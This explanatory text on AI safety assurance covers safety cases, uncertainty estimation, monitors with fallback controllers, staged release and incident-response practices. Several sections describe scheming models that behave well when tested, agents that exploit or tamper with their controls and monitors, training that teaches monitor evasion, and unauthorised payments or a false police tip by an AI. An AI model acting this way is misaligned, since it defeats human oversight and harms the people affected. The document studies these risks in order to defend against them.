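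They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts typically make separate estimates, consider one another's reasons and revise their answers, to assign probabilities to the lowest-level statements. They replaced the human experts with language models, which makes the process easier to repeat and lets outsiders inspect the reasoning. This is valuable when a developer would otherwise rely on private judgement. But models trained on similar text may make the same errors, so several of them can give the same poor estimate, and repeating the process won't correct an error they all make every time.

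The researchers then combined the probabilities in a fragment of the case with only seven components, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the fragment's overall claim, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. They tried two ways of combining the probabilities. The first multiplies them, which assumes that they are independent:

$$0.993^7 \approx 0.952.$$

The second adds up the doubts, which gives $7 \times 0.7\% = 4.9\%$. This sum is an upper limit on the chance that at least one component is false, whether or not the components are independent. With 95% confidence in each component, multiplying gives only 70% overall, and adding the doubts guarantees only 65%. A case with 70 components would need about 99.93% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

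Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach such levels, especially for judgements about future events. They add that the result depends on the structure of the argument and might improve if several different arguments supported the same claim. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if the model can hide its ability from every test, both arguments could fail for the same reason.

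Although the numbers were hard to justify, producing them improved the case. Barrett and colleagues recommend prioritising defeaters by how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. They also want people from outside the company to look for defeaters. This advice seems more useful than the overall percentage, since a developer can follow it without knowing whether its confidence is 90% or 95%.

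### The dispute over advanced AI

An inability argument works only while a model lacks the relevant ability. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it wasn't yet obvious how to make a safety case against some threats from models with sophisticated strategic abilities. Since AISI's tests in July 2026, developers of the most capable models can no longer assume that an inability argument about cyberattacks will work. They need to argue either that safeguards would stop the model from doing harm (a control argument) or that it wouldn't do the harm even if it could (a trustworthiness argument).

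In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training continues. Two months later, Long argued that the method depends on a science of agents that doesn't exist.

Such a science would matter because there is no well-tested theory of how training produces goals in a highly capable agent, or of how those goals lead to actions under new conditions. An engineer who argues that a bridge will stand, by contrast, can use theories of loads and materials tested on thousands of other bridges. Traditional safety engineering also deals mainly with complicated systems whose parts people designed. A trained model's parts are hard to understand, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

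*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety argument for a model trained through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can assess answers that would be difficult to check directly. The argument depends on four claims: the model has become good at debate, good performance in debate means that it is mostly honest, it won't become significantly less honest in use, and its work can tolerate some errors. The paper identifies open research problems that would have to be solved before the argument could be compelling. The second claim is close to the science that Long says is missing, because it links success in training to a general disposition.

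The Effective Altruism Forum essay *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* estimates how strong the evidence against scheming would have to be. A scheming model secretly pursues its own goals and behaves well to avoid detection. The essay puts the chance that favourable evidence would reduce the probability of scheming to about 3% at only about 15%. Reaching an existential risk of 0.25% would then take further evidence that is about 13 times as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't.

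These are one person's estimates, but the arithmetic shows why good behaviour in tests isn't enough. If a scheming model would pass a test nine times out of ten, a model that isn't scheming is only about 1.1 times as likely to pass. Repeating the test helps little if a scheming model that recognises it once will recognise it every time.

Safety engineers can reply that a control argument, like the case for the motorway car's speed limiter, requires less knowledge of the agent than Long's objection suggests. For example, a developer might argue that a model can't reach the internet whatever it tries to do. The developer must then show that the safeguards work, and safeguards can fail too, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

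They can also limit what the case has to establish. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A case for an invoice agent with a spending limit and no permission to delete files needs far less theory than one for a general agent with access to a company's servers. But developers want general agents because they can do many kinds of work, and the narrow case covers the systems that raise the least concern.

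Their best reply is that the missing science is a reason to require safety cases. If a developer can't explain why the next stage of training is acceptably safe, a rule that requires an explanation should stop the training. On this view, Long's objection describes the rule's effect without showing that the rule is wrong.

That reply depends on reviewers who are willing and able to reject a weak case. A company that has spent billions on a model has a strong incentive to present whatever evidence it has as sufficient, and a long document full of diagrams could falsely reassure readers. Independent reviewers who look for defeaters reduce this danger, but they can't provide the missing theory.

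The objection is strongest against trustworthiness arguments, which depend on how the model will behave when nobody can stop it. It is also stronger before training than before release, because the developer has to argue about a model that nobody can test yet. A case for continuing training would therefore have to rely mainly on containment and checks at intermediate stages. Such a case might justify a limited next step, but it couldn't establish that the finished model will be safe to release.

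### Can one number express the confidence?

Burton and Herd use a hierarchy by the economist Sheila Dow to separate four levels of uncertainty. For the roadworks signs, the first is chance variation, such as whether the network will recognise the next sign. The second concerns how precisely 40,000 pictures determine the network's recall. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete and valid, including the labels and the choice of pictures. The fourth concerns whether the engineers understand the structure of the problem at all.

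Statistical methods work well for the first two levels, and subjective logic is an attempt to handle the third. Ontological uncertainty arises at the fourth. Suppose workers close a lane before putting up a sign. The car could drive into the closed lane even if the network's recall were 100%, because recall counts only the signs that exist. Adjusting the 98.76% can't account for this, because the engineers asked about signs when they should also have asked about roadworks without signs. Burton and Herd say that reliable quantitative statements are impossible at this level and that assessors have to depend largely on qualitative judgement.

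Another way to score a case is to count the defeaters that engineers have eliminated. Herd and Burton describe a method in which eliminating three of five gives a score of 3/5, and caution that this doesn't mean 60% confidence. If a careful reviewer then finds a sixth defeater, the score falls to 3/6, even though the engineers now know more about their system. A less careful review can therefore produce a higher score.

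A single confidence figure can still be useful if everybody remembers the assumptions behind it. It can show which of two designs has the stronger case under the same assumptions, which doubt most weakens a claim, or whether a target is out of reach. For example, seven components with 95% confidence each can't support 95% confidence overall. But "99% confidence that the system is safe" is misleading if the 99% depends on assuming that the list of hazards is complete.

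Assessors could allow for the chance that their list is incomplete. If they are 99% confident given a complete list, and think there is a 5% chance that it is incomplete, they can support only about 94% confidence overall, because they don't know what would happen if something were missing. Reporting 94% is more honest than reporting 99%, but the 5% is a rough judgement, and for a new kind of system there may be hardly any similar lists to base it on.

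It is therefore better to give decision-makers four things separately: the measured failure rate with its statistical bound, the assessors' judgement of the evidence behind it, the remaining defeaters, and the assumptions that, if false, would invalidate the whole argument. Barrett and colleagues recommend presenting confidence to executives visually where possible, since many have a limited technical background. A diagram that marks the weakest branches of the argument would help them more than a coloured dial showing 95%.

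### Deciding under the doubt that remains

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy lists four ways to manage an assurance deficit. Engineers can change the design or requirements, restrict how people use the system, gather more information, or accept the risk. The right choice depends partly on whether the doubt could change the decision.

Suppose the invoice agent saves the firm €1,500 a month but might transfer the whole €100,000 in the firm's account to a fraudster. The owner thinks the chance of this is between 0.1% and 2% a month and has no good reason to prefer any figure in that range. For €300 a month, a clerk could approve larger payments, which would limit the possible loss to €10,000. The table shows the expected monthly gain after subtracting the expected loss and the cost of the clerk.

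| | Chance of fraud 0.1% | Chance of fraud 2% |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | €1,400 | −€500 |
| Limit with clerk | €1,190 | €1,000 |

The limit is worth paying for if the chance of fraud is above about 0.33% a month. The owner could try to find out whether it is, but the agent is worth using with the limit at any probability in the range. Compared with having no limit, it costs at most €210 a month and could save €1,500. An owner who would go bankrupt after losing €100,000 has an even stronger reason to choose the limit, because the expected value includes the money lost but not the further harm of bankruptcy.

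A restriction can also protect against hazards that nobody has listed. If the agent can send only standard messages that a person has written, it can't agree to new payment terms in the firm's name, even if nobody predicted that it might try. Restrictions are therefore usually a better response to ontological uncertainty than measuring known failures further, though they make the agent less useful. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy suggests relaxing them as people learn more from operating the system, which means updating the safety case after release.

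Some systems could cause unacceptable harm however their use is restricted. If the evidence about such a system fits both a tolerable and an intolerable risk, the developer has to gather evidence that distinguishes the two or hold back the system, rather than choose a probability in the middle. Accepting the risk is harder to justify when it falls on others. The invoice agent's owner can choose to risk the firm's own money, but a company that makes a driverless car is also deciding for other people on the road.

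## Monitoring, staged release and approval of systems that keep changing

If tests, forecasts and a safety case leave serious doubt about how a system will behave, its developers can still release it in a way that limits the harm if they are wrong. They can make it stop when its estimated uncertainty is high, route its most dangerous actions through a simple controller, and start with few users. These measures work only if a person or an automated monitor detects trouble in time.

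### What disagreement between networks measures

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. If the members disagree about an input, the system can slow down or ask for help. A common measure of disagreement is

$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(q_m),$$

where $M$ is the number of members, $q_m$ the probabilities that member $m$ gives and $H$ the entropy. Suppose the motorway car has two networks, and one gives a 90% chance that the grey shape ahead is a lorry while the other gives 10%. Their average is 50%, and the disagreement is 0.53 bits, by the same calculation as for the Swiss invoices. If both networks had said 50%, the average would be just as uncertain but the disagreement would be zero. Engineers often treat this disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

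Young shows that disagreement within an ensemble can reflect the training procedure instead of the epistemic uncertainty. One experiment uses the noisy version of the two-condition example, with no data from the condition that matters, so the epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.53 bits. Without data to identify the hidden value, a network minimises its loss by answering 50%, and enough training brings every member of the ensemble to that answer. In ensembles of eight small networks, the disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits after 3,000 times as much training. To report the uncertainty correctly, half the members would have had to answer 10% and the other half 90%. Checking the networks' calibration would not reveal the problem, because outcomes given a probability of 50% do occur half the time.

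The opposite can happen when the training examples don't determine all of a model's weights. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero in every training example. Training sets $w_1$ but never changes $w_2$, so each member of the ensemble keeps the random $w_2$ it started with. On a new input with $x_2 = 1$, the members disagree because of those starting values. If the engineers double the scale of the starting weights, the variance of the predictions quadruples, even though the data are the same. Young tested this with larger models of the same type (60 weights and 20 examples), and the measured variance differed from the predicted variance by a median of 1.9%.

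Young acknowledges that ensembles in practical use fall between these two extremes. There is a reasonable case for using them. In the second example, the members agree whenever $x_2$ is zero and disagree more as it grows. Under standard assumptions about the true weights, the ensemble's variance is wrong by the same factor for every input, so it still ranks the inputs correctly. That is enough for an engineer who only wants to send the most doubtful tenth of inputs to a person. Young also cites an earlier finding by Ian Osband and colleagues that ensembles can measure ignorance properly if their starting weights represent plausible beliefs and training keeps each member anchored to its own starting weights.

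Experience with retrained networks gives mixed support for using disagreement between them as a warning. D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers varied far more on pixelated pictures than on ordinary ones, so comparing their answers would have given some warning. But the CoinRun agents learned to run right whatever their random seed, so an ensemble of them would have agreed while running past the coin. Agreement is therefore only weak evidence that it is safe to continue, although disagreement is a good reason to stop.

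### Unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs calculates how far a new input is from the training data. For example, it might compare the network's internal representation of a picture with those of the most similar training pictures. Engineers then choose a threshold, perhaps one that flags 5% of familiar pictures. They cannot set in advance the rate at which the detector catches unfamiliar pictures, because nobody can collect a representative sample of all the pictures unlike those in the system's training data.

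Even a good detector of unfamiliar pictures can raise mostly false alarms. If one picture in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90% of unfamiliar pictures and 5% of familiar ones, then 1,000 pictures will produce on average about 50 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones. The detector may also miss a lorry with a picture of an empty road on its doors, because empty roads are among the most familiar things in the training data.

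A simpler method is to rely on the network's own confidence, but networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike their training data. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) presents a network that can assign belief to a set of answers, such as "lorry or open road", without dividing it between them. In its experiments, this network detected unfamiliar inputs better than traditional approaches did. Engineers would still have to choose a detection threshold.

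### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, offers a mathematical guarantee. It replaces a single answer with a list of possible answers and controls how often the list omits the correct one. The invoice agent's owner could use it to check which supplier sent an invoice:

1. The owner takes 999 past invoices that played no part in training and whose suppliers are known.
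2. For each one, the owner calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the correct supplier.
3. The owner puts the scores in order and takes the 950th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new invoice, the agent lists every supplier whose score would be at or below the threshold.

If the new invoice is exchangeable with the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. The list therefore has at least a 95% chance of containing the correct supplier. This is true even if the agent is bad at recognising suppliers, although its lists will then be long.

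The agent could pay automatically when the list contains one name and ask a clerk otherwise, but the 95% is an average over all invoices. Out of 1,000 invoices, 500 might produce a single name, and all 50 of the expected errors could be among them. One automatic payment in ten would then go to the wrong supplier. If only 2% of invoices are foreign, the list could be wrong for every one of them and the average could still be 95%. The guarantee also doesn't cover a fraudster's email, because an email written to deceive the agent doesn't come from the same source as last year's invoices.

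### A simple controller that can take over

A system's uncertainty estimates don't help when it is wrong but reports high confidence. Salako and Muhammad describe a design that doesn't depend on these estimates. A "doer", which contains the learned software, proposes a movement for the car, and a "checker" approves or rejects it. After a rejection, a "fallback" controller brings the car to the least dangerous state available, such as a stop on the hard shoulder. If engineers can verify the checker, the fallback and the switch between them, they can argue that the car is safe without knowing what the doer will propose.

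The argument depends on choosing the right limit. A car travelling at speed $v$ needs a stopping distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $t$ is the delay before the brakes work and $a$ the deceleration. At 110 km/h, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the distance is 93 metres. If the fallback always takes over before a stationary obstacle is that close, the car will stop in time. On ice, where the deceleration might be only 2 m/s², it needs 249 metres, so the proof also depends on an assumption about the road.

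The checker must also detect the obstacle. If it uses the same vision network as the doer, the photograph on the lorry will cause both to miss it. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detects the doors whatever picture is on them.

A monitor can easily measure speed and distance, but recognising many hazards requires judgement. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, argue that safety monitors don't make it easier to demonstrate the safety of a car for general use, because nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness separately from the car it monitors. Suppose a driving system makes a dangerous proposal once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one dangerous proposal in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives one failure in 10 million hours, but only if the monitor also misses one in 1,000 of this particular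 system's dangerous proposals. As engineers correct the errors that the monitor catches, the remaining errors will increasingly be those it misses.

A fallback also needs a safe state to go to. The invoice agent has one, because it can hold a payment and ask the clerk, which usually delays the payment by a few hours. The car may not have one, since stopping in a live motorway lane is dangerous too.

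### Starting small

Developers can also limit how many people a mistake affects. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only large-scale use can resolve the remaining uncertainty about a self-driving car, but that uncertainty makes large-scale use hard to justify. It proposes that developers show they expect acceptable safety at release, and support that expectation with testing, rigorous engineering, feedback from use and a good safety culture.

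Bishop and colleagues give a mathematical account of "confidence bootstrapping", a common way out of the circle. A little confidence justifies a little driving, and if that driving goes well, it justifies more. They ask how likely the fleet is to complete a stated further distance without an accident, rather than whether a car is safer than human drivers, which would take an impractical distance to show. The fleet's "confidence horizon" is the distance it can drive before the risk of an accident exceeds an accepted limit.

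A simplified calculation shows how this works. Engineers are 90% sure that the car's risk over the whole trial is negligible, and have no justified belief about how dangerous it is otherwise. The fleet has driven $n$ kilometres without an accident, and the company wants to drive another $kn$. If $x$ is the chance that a dangerous car would have completed the first $n$ kilometres safely, the chance of an accident in the next stage is

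$$\frac{0.1\,(x - x^{1+k})}{0.9 + 0.1x}.$$

Conservative Bayesian inference uses the value of $x$ that makes this chance highest.

| Length of the next stage | Highest chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| One tenth of the distance already driven | 0.4% |
| The same distance again | 2.6% |
| Ten times the distance already driven | 7.3% |

For a stage that doubles the distance driven, the worst case is a car that had a 49% chance of getting this far without a crash. A much more dangerous car would probably have crashed already, and a much safer one would probably complete the next stage too. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same pattern, in which a claim about future reliability gets stronger with a stronger initial belief or a higher ratio of past to future operation.

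A company that accepts a 1% risk of an accident at each stage can extend the total distance by about 29% with each one. It would need 18 stages to get from 100,000 km to 10 million km. The risk of an accident along the way could still be as high as 9.5%, so the stages do little to prevent the first accident. Their main benefit is that the company can withdraw a few cars after that accident, rather than thousands.

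The horizon also gets shorter in calendar time as the fleet grows. If each car drives 10,000 km a month, 100 cars use up a horizon of one million kilometres in a month, but 1,000 cars use it up in three days. Bishop and colleagues therefore suggest controlling the growth of the fleet to keep the risk within the limit. They expect it to be easier to gain confidence in small numbers of vehicles with limited tasks in protected places, such as lorries in an open mine, than in cars sold to millions of people.

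### Widening the conditions

Moving to new conditions is harder to justify than driving further in the old ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a car that moves from conditions A to conditions B. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of driving in A and 9% in B, and partly for this reason the assessor is 90% sure that the car is no less safe in B. The car is required to fail in at most 1 in 1,000 scenarios, and the assessor starts out 80% sure that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000.

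After 200 scenarios in B without a failure, confidence is 84.4% if the car has no record in A, and about 89.9% if it has a record of 1,000 failure-free scenarios there. A much longer record in A would add little, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how much that record can raise confidence. Additional driving in B raises confidence more. The 90% figure also needs careful support, since a place can have fewer difficult scenarios than another but worse ones.

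Low exposure can make the early evidence unrepresentative. The invoice agent's owner might first let it draft payments for a clerk to approve, then let it pay known suppliers up to €100, and then raise the limit. A year of correct €100 payments is good evidence that the agent can read invoices but poor evidence that it will resist fraud, because few criminals will put much effort into stealing €100.

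A company that releases a new version every month may never gather much evidence about any one version. It can learn more from each stage of a release if it checks the assumptions in its safety case as well as counting accidents. If the safety case assumes that its self-driving cars notice roadworks signs and a car misses one, the company has a reason to delay the next stage, even if nobody was hurt.

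The early stages of a staged release put some people at risk for the benefit of those who come later. Passengers may accept this, but people in other cars on the same motorway usually have no choice. This is a strong reason to use test tracks and trained safety drivers for as long as they provide useful evidence, and to compensate anyone the trial injures.

Governments now recommend a similar approach for software agents. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) published guidance with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to Edwards (2026), the guidance advises organisations to introduce agents incrementally and keep reassessing them as threats change. TinyFish quotes its advice to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until testing methods mature.

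### Rules for systems that change after approval

*Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) argues that an adaptive system needs assurance throughout its life. People and the system itself keep producing evidence, and the safety argument changes with it. Each update of the argument must be complete before the system does anything the previous version didn't cover. A car can meet this requirement if it learns in the background and keeps using its approved policy until engineers have checked the new one, but it would constantly break the requirement if it changed its policy after every journey. The paper also calls for assurance of the monitoring tools, which can be faulty too.

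ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with road vehicles that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough for some situation, such as a car whose vision network mistakes a photograph for a road. Salako and Muhammad note that the standard calls for safety work during operation as well as before release. ISO/PAS 8800, which followed in December 2024, adapts ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, an older standard on component faults, to AI. These documents describe how to build and maintain a safety argument, but national authorities still decide whether a car may use the road.

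The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices get some changes approved in advance. Under a December 2022 law, a maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. In its final guidance on AI devices, first issued in December 2024, the agency asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the agency approves the plan, the maker can make changes that follow it without applying again.

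Suppose the plan for a program that looks for tumours on scans allows retraining every three months, provided that the new version finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed test set. The agency has then approved a procedure, and its confidence in future versions depends on how well the test identifies bad ones. A maker that tries enough bad versions will probably get one through by luck. If each version is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could also make the program ten points worse, so the protocol should compare every version with the one the agency originally approved.

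The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Providers must also collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and report serious incidents. These duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle legislation, and paying invoices isn't on its list of high-risk uses, so neither the motorway car nor the invoice agent would be directly subject to these duties.

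All these schemes work best when the maker can describe the changes beforehand. A plan to retrain on new scans does this, but a plan to let an agent save whatever notes it finds useful permits almost any change.

### Incidents that nobody ordered

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies use the term "super intelligence" because an executive order now requires it in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

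According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions, such as unauthorised payments, that nobody instructed and that break the limits on its task or on human oversight. But the agencies treat an action as instructed if an attacker tricked the agent into it. It is therefore a control incident if an invoice agent decides on its own to empty the reserve account, but not if a fraudulent email persuades it to do so. The distinction helps investigators look for the cause, although the firm loses the same amount either way.

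The practices described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. Under these practices, developers should give agents only the access they need, keep logs where agents can't change them, and place "canaries", which raise an alarm if an agent goes somewhere it shouldn't. Developers should also have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or something tampers with it.

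Before restarting an agent, developers should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that a clean restart doesn't show that the original failure is resolved. If the incident happened in training, developers should also avoid making future misbehaviour harder to detect. Simply penalising whatever the monitor caught might teach the model to evade the monitor.

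The practices are less useful to the firms that buy agents or suffer from their mistakes. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at a security company, notes that the recommended monitoring doesn't cover the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. The writer's company has an interest in this conclusion, but the omission matters because the bank's record of the invoice agent's payments may be more reliable than the agent's own log.

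### When monitoring comes too late

Monitoring limits harm that builds up gradually. If failures occur at a rate $r$ and each costs $h$, the loss before somebody stops the system is roughly

$$r\,h\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{stop}}),$$

where the two times are how long it takes to notice the problem and to stop it. If an update makes the invoice agent overpay three invoices a day by €200, a daily check limits the loss to about €600, while a check every 90 days could allow €54,000. But if the agent's first error is to send €100,000 to a fraudster, even an immediate alarm is too late unless the bank can recall the money.

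The owner can sometimes make such an error reversible, for example by delaying payments to new accounts for 24 hours so that a clerk has time to cancel the payments. This does little harm if the agent pays bills a few days early. No similar delay is possible before a collision. At 110 km/h the car travels about 150 metres in the five seconds that a remote supervisor might need to understand a warning, so only an automatic fallback can act in time.

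MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that software agents can fail faster than human responders can react. Even after somebody notices a failure, the agent may be hard to stop because it has access to several services at once. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that disconnecting one computer may not be enough. The invoice agent's owner might also have to cancel its passwords for the bank, the mailbox and the accounting program, and should know how to do this before an emergency.

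Some failures go unnoticed for months. According to TechRadar, Anthropic said that one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 and that this went undetected for 72 days. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) write in a NIST report that validated methods for monitoring AI systems after release are still at an early stage.

An owner can measure how well a monitor detects known kinds of error. For example, if a clerk checks the invoices that an agent approves, the owner can secretly add 20 false ones to the month's post. If the agent approves all 20 and the clerk stops 18, the clerk probably catches most errors of that kind, though with only 20 cases the true rate could be below 70%. The false invoices have to resemble the errors the owner is worried about, and the test doesn't measure how well the clerk detects errors that nobody thought to include.
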